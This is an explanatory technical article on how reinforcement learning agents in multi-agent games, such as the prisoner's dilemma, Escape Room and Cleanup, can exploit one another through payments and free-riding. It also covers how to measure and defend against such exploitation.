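# Defences against exploitation by other learning agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning

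## Learning agents with partly conflicting interests

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. The agents' interests often conflict only in part. For example, self-driving cars from different makers all gain from smooth traffic, but each also gains a little by never giving way. When agents keep learning as they interact, one can profit from another's learning, for example by paying it to do burdensome work and then stopping the payments. Research on defences against such exploitation takes its basic ideas from reinforcement learning and the theory of repeated games.

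### How one agent learns

At each time step, a reinforcement learning agent observes all or part of the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a single number as its reward. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Its return is the sum of its rewards from a given moment on, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The agent learns by changing its policy to increase its expected return.

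Policy gradient methods do this directly. The agent plays an episode (one run of the game from start to finish) and then adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$, usually the weights of a neural network:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \delta \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\bigl(R_t - b(s_t)\bigr)$$

Here $R_t$ is the return from step $t$ on, $\delta$ is the step size, and the gradient term is the direction to move $\theta$ to make the action $a_t$ more probable in the state $s_t$. The update makes an action more likely if its return is above the baseline $b$ and less likely if it is below. The baseline reduces the noise in the updates without changing their average. In an actor-critic method, the agent learns both the policy, called the actor, and the baseline, called the critic, which predicts the expected return from each state.

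An agent that learns with this update responds to a reward in the same way whether it came from another agent or from the environment. The update also does not depend on whether someone else arranged the situations the agent learns from.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard model for several agents is the Markov game, in which the next state depends on the current state and the actions of all the agents. Each agent $i$ has its own reward function, $r_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$. Agents with identical reward functions are a team, while two agents whose rewards always sum to zero are pure opponents. Social dilemmas lie between these cases, because each agent gains by acting selfishly, but they all do worse if they all act selfishly than if they all cooperate.

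The smallest example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses the following rewards, with the row agent's reward first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

In the table, both agents effectively start from −2, and cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. Defecting therefore earns 1 more than cooperating, whatever the partner does. In a single round, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither agent gains by changing its own choice alone. It gives each agent −2, although both would get −1 if they cooperated.

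Simple learners can end up defecting in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, even though both would do better if they cooperated. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) shows this in an appendix for two agents whose probability of cooperating doesn't depend on earlier rounds. Without payments between the agents, each agent's policy gradient is always $-1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Each update therefore lowers the agent's probability of cooperating, however cooperative its partner is.

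Memory can make cooperation worthwhile, because a partner that remembers can reward it in the next round. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) describes a policy by two numbers: $p$, the probability of cooperating after the partner cooperated, and $q$, the probability of cooperating after the partner defected. The difference $r = p - q$ measures how strongly an agent reciprocates. If cooperating reduces an agent's reward by $c$ and raises its partner's by $b$, then each extra unit of cooperation loses the agent $c$ and brings back $b$ times the partner's $r$. Cooperation therefore benefits the agent only if the partner's $r$ exceeds $c/b$, which is 1/2 for the table above. If the partner's $p$ and $q$ are drawn uniformly at random, this happens one time in eight. So against most partners early in training, the gradient points towards defection,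 and as both agents follow it they lose whatever reciprocity they started with.

Foerster and colleagues ran 50 pairs of independent learners, each following the gradient of its own return in the repeated game. At the end of training, the average reward per round was −1.98, almost exactly what players get from permanent mutual defection.

Selfish learners usually end up defecting, but not always. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated populations of 2,500 selfish gradient learners and found that all of them ended up defecting when they shared one learning rate, but a wide enough spread of rates led to stable cooperation. The slow learners kept their high reciprocity long enough for cooperation to become profitable for the others. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that two Q-learners (agents that estimate the return of each action and mostly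 take the best) can move from always defecting to a cooperative policy known as Pavlov, which cooperates whenever both agents made the same move in the last round. The proof covers an agent that learns against itself. Neither result helps much with building a single agent that must interact with unfamiliar agents, since its builder does not choose the other agents' learning rates or algorithms.

### Cooperating with conditions

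An agent that always cooperates has $r = 0$. A learning partner learns to defect against it, because defecting earns the partner 1 more per round and is never punished. The cooperator then gets −3 per round and the partner gets 0. Always defecting is safer because it never earns less than −2 per round, but it rules out the −1 that each agent would get if both cooperated.

Tit-for-tat, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod made famous, avoids both extremes. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Two such agents each earn −1 per round. Against an agent that always defects, tit-for-tat loses 3 in the first round and 2 in each later round, a total of 1 more than if it had defected from the start. Its reciprocity is the highest possible, $r = 1$, and a partner that learns against it has reason to cooperate if the partner gives the future enough weight.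 In the game above, the discount factor $\gamma$ must exceed 1/2, because endless cooperation is worth $-1/(1-\gamma)$ to the partner and endless defection is worth $-2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Foerster and colleagues set $\gamma$ at 0.96.

A more forgiving variant, generous tit-for-tat, always returns cooperation but lets some defections pass, which keeps a single mistake from setting off a long run of retaliation. However, with $p = 1$, an agent that forgives more than half of all defections has an $r$ below 1/2, which makes defecting against it the better choice again.

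### Dilemmas that unfold over time

Tit-for-tat needs to know what the other agent just did, and in the prisoner's dilemma that is easy because cooperation is a single move. In richer games it is a pattern of behaviour over hundreds of steps. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, carried the definition over by sorting whole policies into a cooperative set and a defecting set and measuring the long-run payoffs when policies from the two sets meet. Write $R$ for the payoff when both cooperate, $P$ when both defect, $S$ for the cooperator who meets a defector, and $T$ for that defector. A two-agent Markov game is a sequential social dilemma if, from some state,

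- $R > P$ and $R > S$, so that mutual cooperation beats both mutual defection and cooperating alone;
- $2R > T + S$, so that cooperating together beats taking turns at exploiting each other;
- $T > R$ (greed) or $P > S$ (fear), or both.

The prisoner's dilemma above, with $R=-1$, $P=-2$, $S=-3$ and $T=0$, satisfies all of these conditions. An agent may defect out of greed, to take advantage of a partner that cooperates, or out of fear that its partner might defect.

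*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) defines a social dilemma for more than two agents by comparing what one agent earns by cooperating and by defecting as the number of other cooperators grows. An agent must earn more when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects or when it is the only cooperator. It must also earn more by defecting than by cooperating when few of the others cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or in both cases.

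The sorting step involves judgement because behaviour comes in degrees. Leibo and colleagues had to pick thresholds, and in an apple-gathering game they classed policies by how often an agent fired a beam that temporarily removed its rival. The strength of a claim that an agent "cooperates" in such a game therefore depends on how well the measure captures cooperation.

### Escape Room, Cleanup and Harvest

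Much of the experimental work uses three games.

Yang and colleagues introduced Escape Room, written ER(N, M), in which M of the N agents must pull a lever before any other agent can leave by the door, with M smaller than N. Each agent can be at the start, at the lever or at the door. An agent receives −1 for pulling the lever, 10 for going through the open door, and −1 for moving while too few agents pull the lever. An episode ends when an agent leaves or after five steps. The highest total reward for the group is 9 in ER(2,1), where one agent receives −1 and the other 10, and 8 in ER(3,2). Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, the best outcome requires the agents to take different roles rather than all cooperate. An agent that pulls the lever cannot use the door afterwards, so it can gain only if the agent that leaves gives it a reward. When agents could not reward each other, independent policy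 gradient agents either stayed at the start or went straight for the closed door.

In Cleanup, agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect in an orchard. Waste builds up in a river some distance away, and the growth rate of apples falls linearly with the amount of waste, reaching zero at a threshold. The river starts out too dirty for any apples to grow, so an agent must leave the orchard to clean it. This is a public goods problem because cleaning earns no reward in itself, and any agent in the orchard can collect the apples that grow as a result.

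In Harvest, by contrast, agents share a resource that they can use up. Each apple again gives a reward of 1, but apples grow back only near other apples. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of fast implementations of such games, includes a version in which an empty spot regrows its apple with probability 0.025 per step if at least three apples remain nearby, 0.005 if two remain, 0.001 if one remains, and 0 if none remain. An agent that takes the last apple in a patch gets a reward of 1, but the patch never regrows.

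Papers use different versions of these games, so their scores are not comparable. Hughes and colleagues used five agents in both games. Yang and colleagues played Cleanup on small maps with 50-step episodes, and removed the agents' ability to turn so that no agent could clean the river from inside the orchard.

Independent learners do badly in both apple games. Hughes and colleagues' actor-critic agents failed to reach good group outcomes in either. Guo and colleagues trained agents with a more recent actor-critic method, once on individual rewards and once on a common reward, where every agent received the group's total. The return was 0 with individual rewards and 970 with the common reward in Cleanup, and 67 with individual rewards and 420 with the common reward in the open-field version of Harvest.

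A common reward could resolve the conflict between agents' interests, but it requires someone with authority over every agent's reward function, and Yang and colleagues point out that self-interested parties may not accept it. It also produces agents that others can exploit. Guo and colleagues put agents trained on the common reward together with agents trained on their own rewards. In open-field Harvest, one selfish agent did severe damage by picking every apple in patches where the cooperators held back, having learned to leave apples unpicked. In Cleanup, once at least three agents cleaned the river, another agent did better by staying in the orchard.

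### Learning from a moving target

An independent learner treats the other agents as part of its environment. This is harmless if their policies stay fixed, but a co-learning agent, which updates its policy during the interaction, changes the value of its partners' actions. If a partner plays tit-for-tat and then drifts towards defection, for example, the reward for cooperating falls from −1 to −3 although the rules are the same, and the agent's earlier experience becomes misleading. *Deception in Social Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021), a review of manipulation among agents that can alter each other's rewards, notes that single-agent methods lose their guarantees under these conditions. They may still work in practice, or learning may become unstable and fail.

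Each agent's actions also help produce the experience its partners learn from, so an agent that takes this into account can choose actions to influence its partners' next updates.

For the purposes of a defence, an agent is exploited if it ends up with less than it would have had by ignoring the others' influence, counting its reward from the environment plus the payments it receives minus the payments it makes. An agent can therefore earn less than its partner without being exploited. When one of Foerster and colleagues' opponent-shaping agents, which allow for the partner's next update, met an ordinary learner, it earned −1.28 per round and the learner earned −1.54. The learner still did better for being steered, since two ordinary learners playing each other earned only −1.99 each. A cooperator stuck at −3, by contrast, is exploited if defecting would have secured it −2.

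One learning agent can exploit another in three ways. It can reward the other for doing work that carries a penalty, then stop the rewards once the work has become part of the other's policy. In Escape Room, for example, an agent may keep pulling the lever at a penalty of 1 after the rewards have ended. The exploiting agent can also choose its actions so that the other's updates lead to a policy that benefits the exploiter and harms the other. Finally, it can free-ride, for example by eating the apples in Cleanup while another agent cleans the river.

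## How payments between agents lead to exploitation

The most direct way to influence what another agent learns is to pay it. The best-known method is Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), which Yang and colleagues introduced in the same paper as Escape Room. In LIO, each agent can be both a giver, which sends payments, and a recipient, which learns from them. The giver's ordinary learning rule can leave the recipient worse off than if it had never received a payment, even though neither role involves any intent to exploit.

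### The payment channel in LIO

An LIO agent has a policy that chooses its actions and a separately trained incentive function that sets payments to other agents. The incentive function is a second neural network, with parameters $\eta$. It takes the agent's own observation and the actions the other agents have just chosen, and outputs a payment for each of them. Payments range from 0 to 3 in the prisoner's dilemma and from 0 to 2 in Escape Room and Cleanup. The maximum payments are large enough to outweigh what a recipient loses by cooperating.

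If $g^{i\to j}_t$ is the payment from agent $i$ to agent $j$ at step $t$, the recipient's total reward is

$$r^j_t = r^{j,\text{env}}_t + \sum_{i \neq j} g^{i\to j}_t$$

The recipient updates its policy parameters from $\theta^j$ to $\hat\theta^j$ by policy gradient on this total.

The giver adjusts $\eta^i$ to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \hat r^{\,i,\text{env}}_t\Bigr] \;-\; \alpha \sum_t \gamma^t \sum_{j\neq i} g^{i\to j}_t$$

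The expectation is the giver's own return from the environment after the recipients have updated their policies. The subtracted term is the cost of the payments, weighted by $\alpha$. The objective does not include the recipients' welfare.

Because payments work only through the recipient's learning, each training iteration uses two episodes. The agents first play an episode with their current policies and payments, and each recipient updates its policy on the result. They then play another episode with the updated policies, and each giver uses its return from this episode to adjust its incentive function. The gradient follows the same path:

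$$\nabla_{\eta^i} J^i = \sum_{j\neq i} \bigl(\nabla_{\eta^i}\hat\theta^j\bigr)^{T}\, \nabla_{\hat\theta^j} J^i$$

Here $J^i$ is the giver's environment return in the later episode. $\nabla_{\eta^i}\hat\theta^j$ measures how different payments would have changed the recipient's update, and $\nabla_{\hat\theta^j} J^i$ measures how a change in the recipient's policy affects this return.

In its basic form, LIO reads the recipient's parameters, which an independent agent would be unlikely to allow. Yang and colleagues also tested a version that estimates the recipient's policy from its actions and simulates how the recipient will update it. This version solved Escape Room with two and three agents, though it learned more slowly. It still requires information about the recipient's observations and rewards, and the recipient must be known to learn by reinforcement learning.

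The prisoner's dilemma shows the mechanism in numbers. Suppose the giver pays $g_C$ when the recipient cooperates and $g_D$ when it defects. For agents that ignore earlier rounds, the recipient's gradient changes from $-1/(1-\gamma)$ to

$$\frac{g_C - g_D - 1}{1-\gamma}$$

The recipient therefore learns to cooperate once the payment for cooperating, $g_C$, exceeds the payment for defecting, $g_D$, by more than 1. This is its opportunity cost, the reward it gives up by not taking its best selfish action. The giver gains 2 per round when the recipient cooperates, so without a cost for paying, its gradient always raises $g_C$ and lowers $g_D$. Yang and colleagues prove from these updates that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation. In their experiments, the pairs ended near the best joint reward of −2 per round.

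LIO agents also came close to the maximum group return in Escape Room, where the agent that left by the door paid others to pull the lever. In two-agent Cleanup, one agent cleaned the river while the other collected almost all the apples and paid the cleaner. The pair approached the score of a centrally trained team.

### Why a "give-reward" action learns poorly

A simpler design adds "give a reward" to the list of actions and trains the agents with ordinary reinforcement learning. In Escape Room with two agents, for example, one agent could have an extra action that sends a reward of 2 to the other. The giver has difficulty learning the benefit of this action because a policy gradient credits an action with rewards later in the same episode, but the recipient changes its behaviour only after several updates, usually many episodes later. Within the episode, the payment only reduces the giver's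 reward.

Yang and colleagues tested such agents with fixed payments of 2, 1.5 and 1.1, and with payments of any size up to the cap. The agents solved Escape Room in some runs, but results varied widely. Yang and colleagues also built a giver that held its policy fixed over many of the recipient's episodes before learning from the outcome. This giver worked, but far more slowly than LIO, and it needed a recipient that learned quickly.

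An agent with only a give-reward action is bad at learning to manipulate others, which offers some protection against exploitation. This protection does not apply when the giver can model its partner's learning updates.

### Gifting and who bears the cost

Payments as actions predate LIO. *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020) gave ten agents in Harvest a beam that split a gift of 1 equally among all the agents it reached. The agents could also fire a tagging beam, which removed another agent for 25 steps. The paper compared three rules for who pays for gifts, which the table sets beside LIO.

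| Scheme | Cost to the giver | Total reward of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum gifting | The full value of the gift, at once | Unchanged |
| Fixed budget | None, up to 40 per episode | Rises with each gift |
| Replenishable budget | None, but only 1 to give for every 2 apples collected | Rises with each gift |
| LIO | $\alpha$ times the payment, charged to the incentive function only | Depends on whether the giver's score includes the payments |

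*Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) defines the zero-sum rule for any one-shot game by requiring that the changes in agents' payoffs from gifts add up to zero. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) still uses both the zero-sum rule and the fixed budget, and makes gifting a separate yes-or-no decision so an agent can give without using up its move.

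In Harvest, only zero-sum gifting changed the outcome much. Agents with budgets, like agents with no gifts, over-harvested from roughly episode 1,500 to 3,500. Agents with zero-sum gifts had only a brief dip in performance and reached their final level nearly 2,000 episodes earlier than the others.

Agents paying each other for restraint explains at most part of the success. Early in training the agents took many random actions, including gifts, and under the zero-sum rule each gift that reached another agent reduced the giver's reward by 1. Lupu and Precup believe that agents therefore learned early to tag anyone in range, which removed the neighbours who would have received the gifts. When over-harvesting began, these agents had already learned to tag others to reduce competition for apples. There was also some sign of restraint. With both beams disabled, agents trained with zero-sum gifts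 harvested more sustainably than the others between episodes 1,500 and 3,000, but they ended up just as greedy.

Under all three rules, the agents eventually almost stopped giving, though they still used the gift action as a way to wait once a budget had run out. Lupu and Precup explain that not giving is a best response, because each agent does better by accepting gifts and spending its own time on apples. Their agents could not tell one another apart, so they could not favour those who gave in return. Lupu and Precup conclude that generosity will last only if agents have some way to identify "cheaters".

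### Why payments stop once the work is learned

In LIO, an agent can pay another to cooperate while defecting itself. Yang and colleagues paired one LIO agent with a plain policy gradient agent that could receive payments but not send them. In the prisoner's dilemma, the LIO agent learned to defect and the plain agent learned to cooperate, for a joint reward near −3 per round. The LIO agent could pay its partner more than 1 for cooperating, but received nothing for cooperating itself, so its gradient still pointed towards defection.

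This does not yet show exploitation. The plain agent received −3 from the environment, compared with −2 under mutual defection, so any payment above 1 would have left it better off. The size of the payments cannot be inferred from the joint reward, but Yang and colleagues set the cost coefficient $\alpha$ to zero in this game, so the giver had no reason to reduce them.

When payments have a cost, the giver does have such a reason. Suppose that the recipient cooperates with probability $x$, that its policy is a neural network with the usual softmax output, and that learning steps are small, with step size $\delta$. Extending the calculation above, one more unit of payment for cooperation raises the giver's environment return by about

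$$\frac{2\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\bigl[x(1-x)\bigr]^2$$

and raises its cost by $\alpha x/(1-\gamma)$. As the recipient's policy settles and $x$ rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the benefit falls by a factor of about 640, while the cost nearly doubles. The gradient then lowers the payment, because the recipient is already cooperating and paying more barely changes its behaviour.

The recipient is slow to respond for a related reason. Its own gradient contains the factor $x(1-x)$, so once payments stop, a recipient that cooperates 99% of the time starts to unlearn cooperation at about 1/25 of the speed of one that cooperates half the time. The more cooperative recipient also rarely defects, so it gets little evidence that defecting would now earn more. If it keeps learning, it will eventually cooperate less, and the giver will again gain from paying. The recipient's loss therefore depends on how long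 it takes to react.

Yang and colleagues' own results include a case of exploitation through payments. In a one-sided version of Escape Room, only agent A1 can leave by the door, and only agent A2 can pull the lever, at a penalty of 1. When A1 was an LIO agent and A2 a plain policy gradient agent, they together earned close to 9, the maximum, but A2's average reward, including payments, settled between −1 and 0. When A1 was also a plain agent, A2 learned to stay put and got 0. A1 therefore exploited A2 by the definition used here. Yang and colleagues explain that A1 did not have to keep its payments above 1, because A2 had learned to pull the lever in early episodes and then explored too little to go back to staying put.

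Chelărescu (2021), in *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found the same pattern with two LIO agents. He reduced the reward for leaving the room from 10 to 1.1, and independent agents learned to stay at the start and got 0. With LIO, one agent kept pulling the lever after the payments had stopped, while the other took the whole reward for leaving. Paying the lever-puller its opportunity cost of 1 would have left the other agent only 0.1, so that agent had a strong reason to stop paying.

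Withdrawal doesn't always work. When Chelărescu ran LIO in Cleanup with its default settings, the agent collecting apples paid the cleaner so much that it ended at about −60, while the cleaner reached about 100. Independent agents earned about 5 each. Whenever the collector cut its payments, the cleaner stopped cleaning. The collector probably overpaid because LIO's default $\alpha$ in Cleanup is 0.0001, so the collector's learning gave almost no weight to the cost of its payments, which Chelărescu's scores counted in full. Yang and colleagues report that $\alpha$ is hard to set, because a large value drives payments to zero before the agents have learned what payments do, and a value of zero can lead to pointless spending.

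A giver has less reason to stop paying when the recipient keeps exploring. Yang and colleagues observed that givers kept paying correctly in Escape Room, where the agents continued to take at least 10% of their actions at random in the two-agent game and 30% in the three-agent game. They attribute this to the risk that a recipient would stop cooperating. By acting randomly, the recipient also learns what it could earn by refusing to work, but this exploration lowers its reward even when its partner is honest.

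Yang and colleagues leave open how to prevent an agent from misusing the incentive function to exploit others. They suggest looking to research on reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces rewards. They also note that LIO recipients cannot refuse payments, and that a more intelligent agent might accept only some of them, depending on how the giver behaves. Chelărescu later tested a simple form of refusal, an action that discards incoming payments.

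### Deliberate manipulation in PIMbot

*PIMbot* (Nikkhoo, Li and colleagues, 2023) studied what happens when one agent tries to manipulate the others. The experiments placed a manipulator among LIO agents in Escape Room and the prisoner's dilemma, using simulated wheeled robots, with ten runs per environment. The manipulator could misuse the payment channel or change its own behaviour in the game.

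In one tactic, the manipulator ignored incoming payments and learned from environment reward alone, but still paid the others by the usual LIO rule. It consistently earned more than the other agents in both games. In Escape Room, the group also learned faster.

| Game | Episodes to converge, LIO | With a manipulator that ignores payments | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ER(2,1) | 20,000 | 12,500 | 37.5% |
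| ER(4,2) | 14,000 | 10,500 | 25% |

The faster learning probably comes from settling the roles early. In ER(2,1), two ordinary LIO agents must work out which of them will pull the lever. No one can reward the manipulator for pulling it, so only its partner can take that role. In the prisoner's dilemma, where the best joint outcome requires both agents to cooperate, the same tactic can benefit the manipulator at the group's expense.

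Nikkhoo and colleagues compared the manipulator's reward with the other agents' rewards, not with what those agents could have earned by ignoring the manipulator, so the results do not establish how much the other agents lost. They do show that refusing payments can be an offensive tactic as well as a defence.

The other payment tactic was to send every other agent a constant payment of 50, whatever it did. Nikkhoo and colleagues chose 50 because it exceeds the highest reward in Escape Room, which is 10. The agents sometimes completed the task during roughly the first 1,800 episodes, while they were still exploring, but then the success rate collapsed. Nikkhoo and colleagues point out that recipients had no check on the payments they received. The amount was 25 times the maximum that LIO's own incentive function can send in this game, so a simple cap on accepted payments would have blocked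 most of it.

In an earlier review, Chelărescu described a similar hypothetical attack in Harvest, in which an agent that can give unlimited gifts pays the others to explore less and keeps most of the apples for itself.

### Does a constant payment stop learning?

Nikkhoo and colleagues explain the collapse by saying that the constant dominates the recipient's total reward, so the policy gradient becomes zero and the policy stops changing. The mathematics does not support this. If a payment $C$ is the same whatever the agent does, its average contribution to the gradient is indeed zero:

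$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\bigl[C\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\bigr] = C\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s) = C\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

But the environment rewards still contribute as much to the gradient as before. The gradient depends on the differences in return between actions, and adding the same large constant to every action's return leaves those differences unchanged.

A constant payment can still harm learning by adding noise to the updates. LIO's agents in Escape Room use a policy gradient without a baseline, so each update makes every sampled action more likely in proportion to its return. When each return includes a large payment, the agent strongly reinforces whatever it happened to do. These effects cancel out only over many episodes, and the policy may settle on a poor action first. A learned baseline would largely solve this, because a critic would learn to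 predict the constant payment, and subtracting its prediction would remove the payment from the update.

However, a baseline cannot remove the effect of payments on episode length. The manipulator pays at every step until an agent leaves the room, which ends the episode. With LIO's discount factor of 0.99, a recipient that stays still for all five steps collects about 245 in payments. One that leaves on the first step gets 50 plus the reward of 10 for leaving, a total of 60. Pulling the lever also puts later payments at risk, because it allows someone else to leave. Since the payment is the same at every step, the total grows with the length of the episode. This rewards recipients for never finishing the task, and a recipient with a perfect baseline would learn to stall even more reliably.

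Both this account and the noise fit the pattern of early successes followed by collapse. A game of fixed length could distinguish between the two explanations. In the five-round prisoner's dilemma that Yang and colleagues used, for example, a constant payment would give every policy the same total, so only the noise could do damage. Alternatively, the manipulator in Escape Room could send one fixed sum per episode, regardless of when the episode ends.

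The risk of exploitation also depends on whether payments are deducted from the sender's reward. Under zero-sum gifting they are, so a manipulator that sent 50 per step to win at most 10 would lose heavily, and only an agent intent on causing damage regardless of its own losses would do it. If payments are not deducted, this deterrent disappears.

### Tasks with agents to spare

PIMbot's manipulator could also disrupt the game through its actions, either by staying at the start and doing nothing or by training to minimize its own reward. Both variants reduced the success rate to zero in ER(2,1) and ER(4,3), where success requires every agent. ER(4,2) requires only two agents at the lever and one at the door, and the other three agents learned to finish without the manipulator.

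Nikkhoo and colleagues call tasks such as ER(4,2) redundant, and suggest redesigning tasks to depend on fewer robots. Their evidence is the manipulator's behaviour in the game, which doesn't show that redundancy protects against harmful payments. An agent that pays every teammate to stall could also affect the spare agent. They also suggest keeping some exploration that does not depend on the collaboration protocol, or having a central unit manage policies and payments.

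Liu (2026) revisits PIMbot and again treats manipulating the reward channel and manipulating an agent's policy as complementary ways to change the outcome.

### Recipients that mislead the giver

Recipients can also manipulate givers, because a giver that learns from a recipient's behaviour can learn to reward the wrong actions. Yang and colleagues saw a giver become vulnerable to this in Cleanup. They periodically tested the giver, which collected apples, with three scripted partners, including one that cleaned waste and one that fired the cleaning beam but missed. Up to episode 35,000, the giver paid far more for real cleaning than for misses. After episode 40,000 it also paid for misses, probably because its training partner by then always cleaned successfully, so the giver no longer needed to distinguish the two. A recipient that discovered this could collect payments without cleaning.

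Two works from 2026 analyse this kind of manipulation mathematically. Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, study a leader that sets incentives for a follower whose type, a private characteristic, it must estimate from noisy observations of the follower's actions. The follower knows how the leader learns and can depart from its best immediate action to distort the estimate. A budget $C_T$ limits the expected sum of its squared departures over $T$ rounds. The leader's regret, its accumulated loss from having to learn the follower's type, then grows at best in proportion to

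$$\max\{\log T,\ \min\{C_T, T\}\}$$

With a fixed budget, the leader's average loss per round shrinks towards zero as the game goes on. If the budget grows in proportion to the number of rounds, $T$, the loss per round does not vanish, and no learning rule in the broad class studied can avoid this. A simple learning rule achieves the best possible rate. Under a fixed learning rule, a larger budget for the follower can reduce the leader's regret.

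*The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026) considers a regulator that infers each agent's profile from its behaviour and offers incentives to match. An agent can imitate another profile to make better offers more likely, but it must act against its own preferences for a time. It gains only if the better offers are worth more than what it loses by doing this. Agents in the model do not plan for long-term rewards, and the paper explicitly excludes reinforcement learning strategies, so these limits on manipulation may not hold for a co-learning agent that can accept losses now in return for higher payments later.

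## How to test whether an agent is being exploited

A test for exploitation starts by estimating what the agent would earn without the other agents' influence. This baseline is needed because an agent with a low return might have earned even less alone. The tester then measures how far below the baseline increasingly capable exploiters can push the agent's return, and checks that the agent still gains from partners willing to cooperate.

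### Measuring the shortfall

For agents that can pay one another, Chelărescu measures exploitation by training them twice in the same game, once as independent actor-critic learners and once as LIO agents. The exploitation of agent $i$ in episode $t$ is

$$e^i_t = \max\bigl(0,\; G^i_{t,\text{independent}} - G^i_{t,\text{LIO}}\bigr)$$

Each $G$ is the agent's return in one of the two runs. The LIO return includes the incentive rewards the agent receives, minus those it gives. The measure is zero when the agent does at least as well with incentive rewards as without them.

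In Chelărescu's Cleanup runs, the cleaner ended with a return of about 100 and the apple collector with about −60, while independent agents got about 5 each. The cleaner's exploitation is therefore max(0, 5 − 100) = 0, and the collector's is max(0, 5 + 60) = 65. The collector counts as exploited even though it probably lost by giving the cleaner too much reward, because the formula measures a loss regardless of its cause. The pair's joint return rose from about 10 to about 40, so it would not have revealed the collector's loss.

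Returns vary between training runs, and the formula can make this noise look like exploitation. If an agent's true shortfall is zero but the measured difference has a standard deviation of 10, the formula gives about 4 on average. Testers should therefore average the returns over several runs before taking the maximum. The baseline agent should use the same learning algorithm as the tested agent, with only the payments removed. Yang and colleagues' LIO agents learn by plain policy gradient in Escape Room, so comparing them with an actor-critic learner would change the algorithm as well as the payments.

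The result also depends on the period measured. Suppose that in each of 1,000 episodes an agent receives a reward of 2 and a penalty of 1 for pulling the lever, and that it then keeps pulling for another 200 episodes with the penalty but without the reward. By the end it is losing 1 per episode compared with staying put, but it is still 800 ahead over the whole run. The total shows only whether the agent has lost overall so far, so the final rate is needed to tell whether it will keep losing.

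### Choosing the baseline

If exploitation is measured as how far an agent's return falls below what independent learners get, it can go undetected when those learners do badly. In Escape Room with two agents and a door worth 10, Chelărescu's independent learners both went to the door and neither pulled the lever, so each got −1. An agent that pulls the lever without payment also gets −1, so its measured exploitation is zero even though its partner collects 10. When the door was worth 1.1, independent learners got 0, so pulling the lever without payment counts as an exploitation of 1.

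The agents' early experience explains the difference. A partner that picks among the three positions at random is at the lever a third of the time. Going to the door then earns an average of about 2.7 if the door is worth 10, but −0.3 if it is worth 1.1. Both agents can therefore learn to go to the more valuable door, and they keep going there after both have stopped pulling the lever. However, some of Yang and colleagues' independent agents stayed at the start even when the door was worth 10.

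Another baseline is the guaranteed (maximin) value, the highest expected return an agent can secure whatever the others do. It is 0 in Escape Room, because an agent can always stay put, and −2 per round in the prisoner's dilemma. This baseline doesn't depend on how well a particular pair of agents learned, but in a large game the tester has to estimate it, for instance by training the agent against a partner that tries to minimize its return.

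A stricter baseline is a fair share of what the agents earn together. The table applies an equal split and the other two baselines to cases from the earlier sections. Each cell gives the shortfall, with the baseline in brackets.

| Agent and its return | Independent learners | Guaranteed value | Equal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid lever-puller, door worth 10: −1 | 0 (−1) | 1 (0) | 5.5 (4.5) |
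| Unpaid lever-puller, door worth 1.1: −1 | 1 (0) | 1 (0) | 1.05 (0.05) |
| Apple collector in Cleanup: −60 | 65 (5) | 60 (0) | 80 (20) |
| Learner facing an opponent-shaping agent, prisoner's dilemma: −1.54 per round | 0 (−1.99) | 0 (−2) | 0.13 (−1.41) |

The guaranteed value for Cleanup assumes that agents cannot fine one another.

The last row shows the ordinary learner that Foerster and colleagues paired with an opponent-shaping agent. The ordinary learner got less than half of the benefit of the encounter, and its reward per round was 0.54 lower than under mutual cooperation. Mutual cooperation is a natural baseline in the prisoner's dilemma, but not in Escape Room, because the agents there have different roles and rewards.

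People can also disagree about what is fair. Chelărescu calls a payment fair once it covers the recipient's opportunity cost. If the door is worth 10 and the lever-puller's opportunity cost is 1, a payment of 1 would meet this standard, leaving the lever-puller with a net gain of 0 and its partner with 9.

A sensible baseline for detecting harm is the higher of the independent return and the guaranteed value. An agent can always secure the guaranteed value, so the baseline should not fall below it even when independent learners do badly. The unpaid lever-puller falls 1 short of this baseline in both versions of Escape Room. A fair share is a more useful baseline for judging how the agents divide the gains from cooperation.

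### Partners with fixed or changing behaviour

The cheapest test partner is one that always defects. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, use it to define the safety of a strategy $X$:

$$\text{Safety}(X) = S(X, D) - S(D, D)$$

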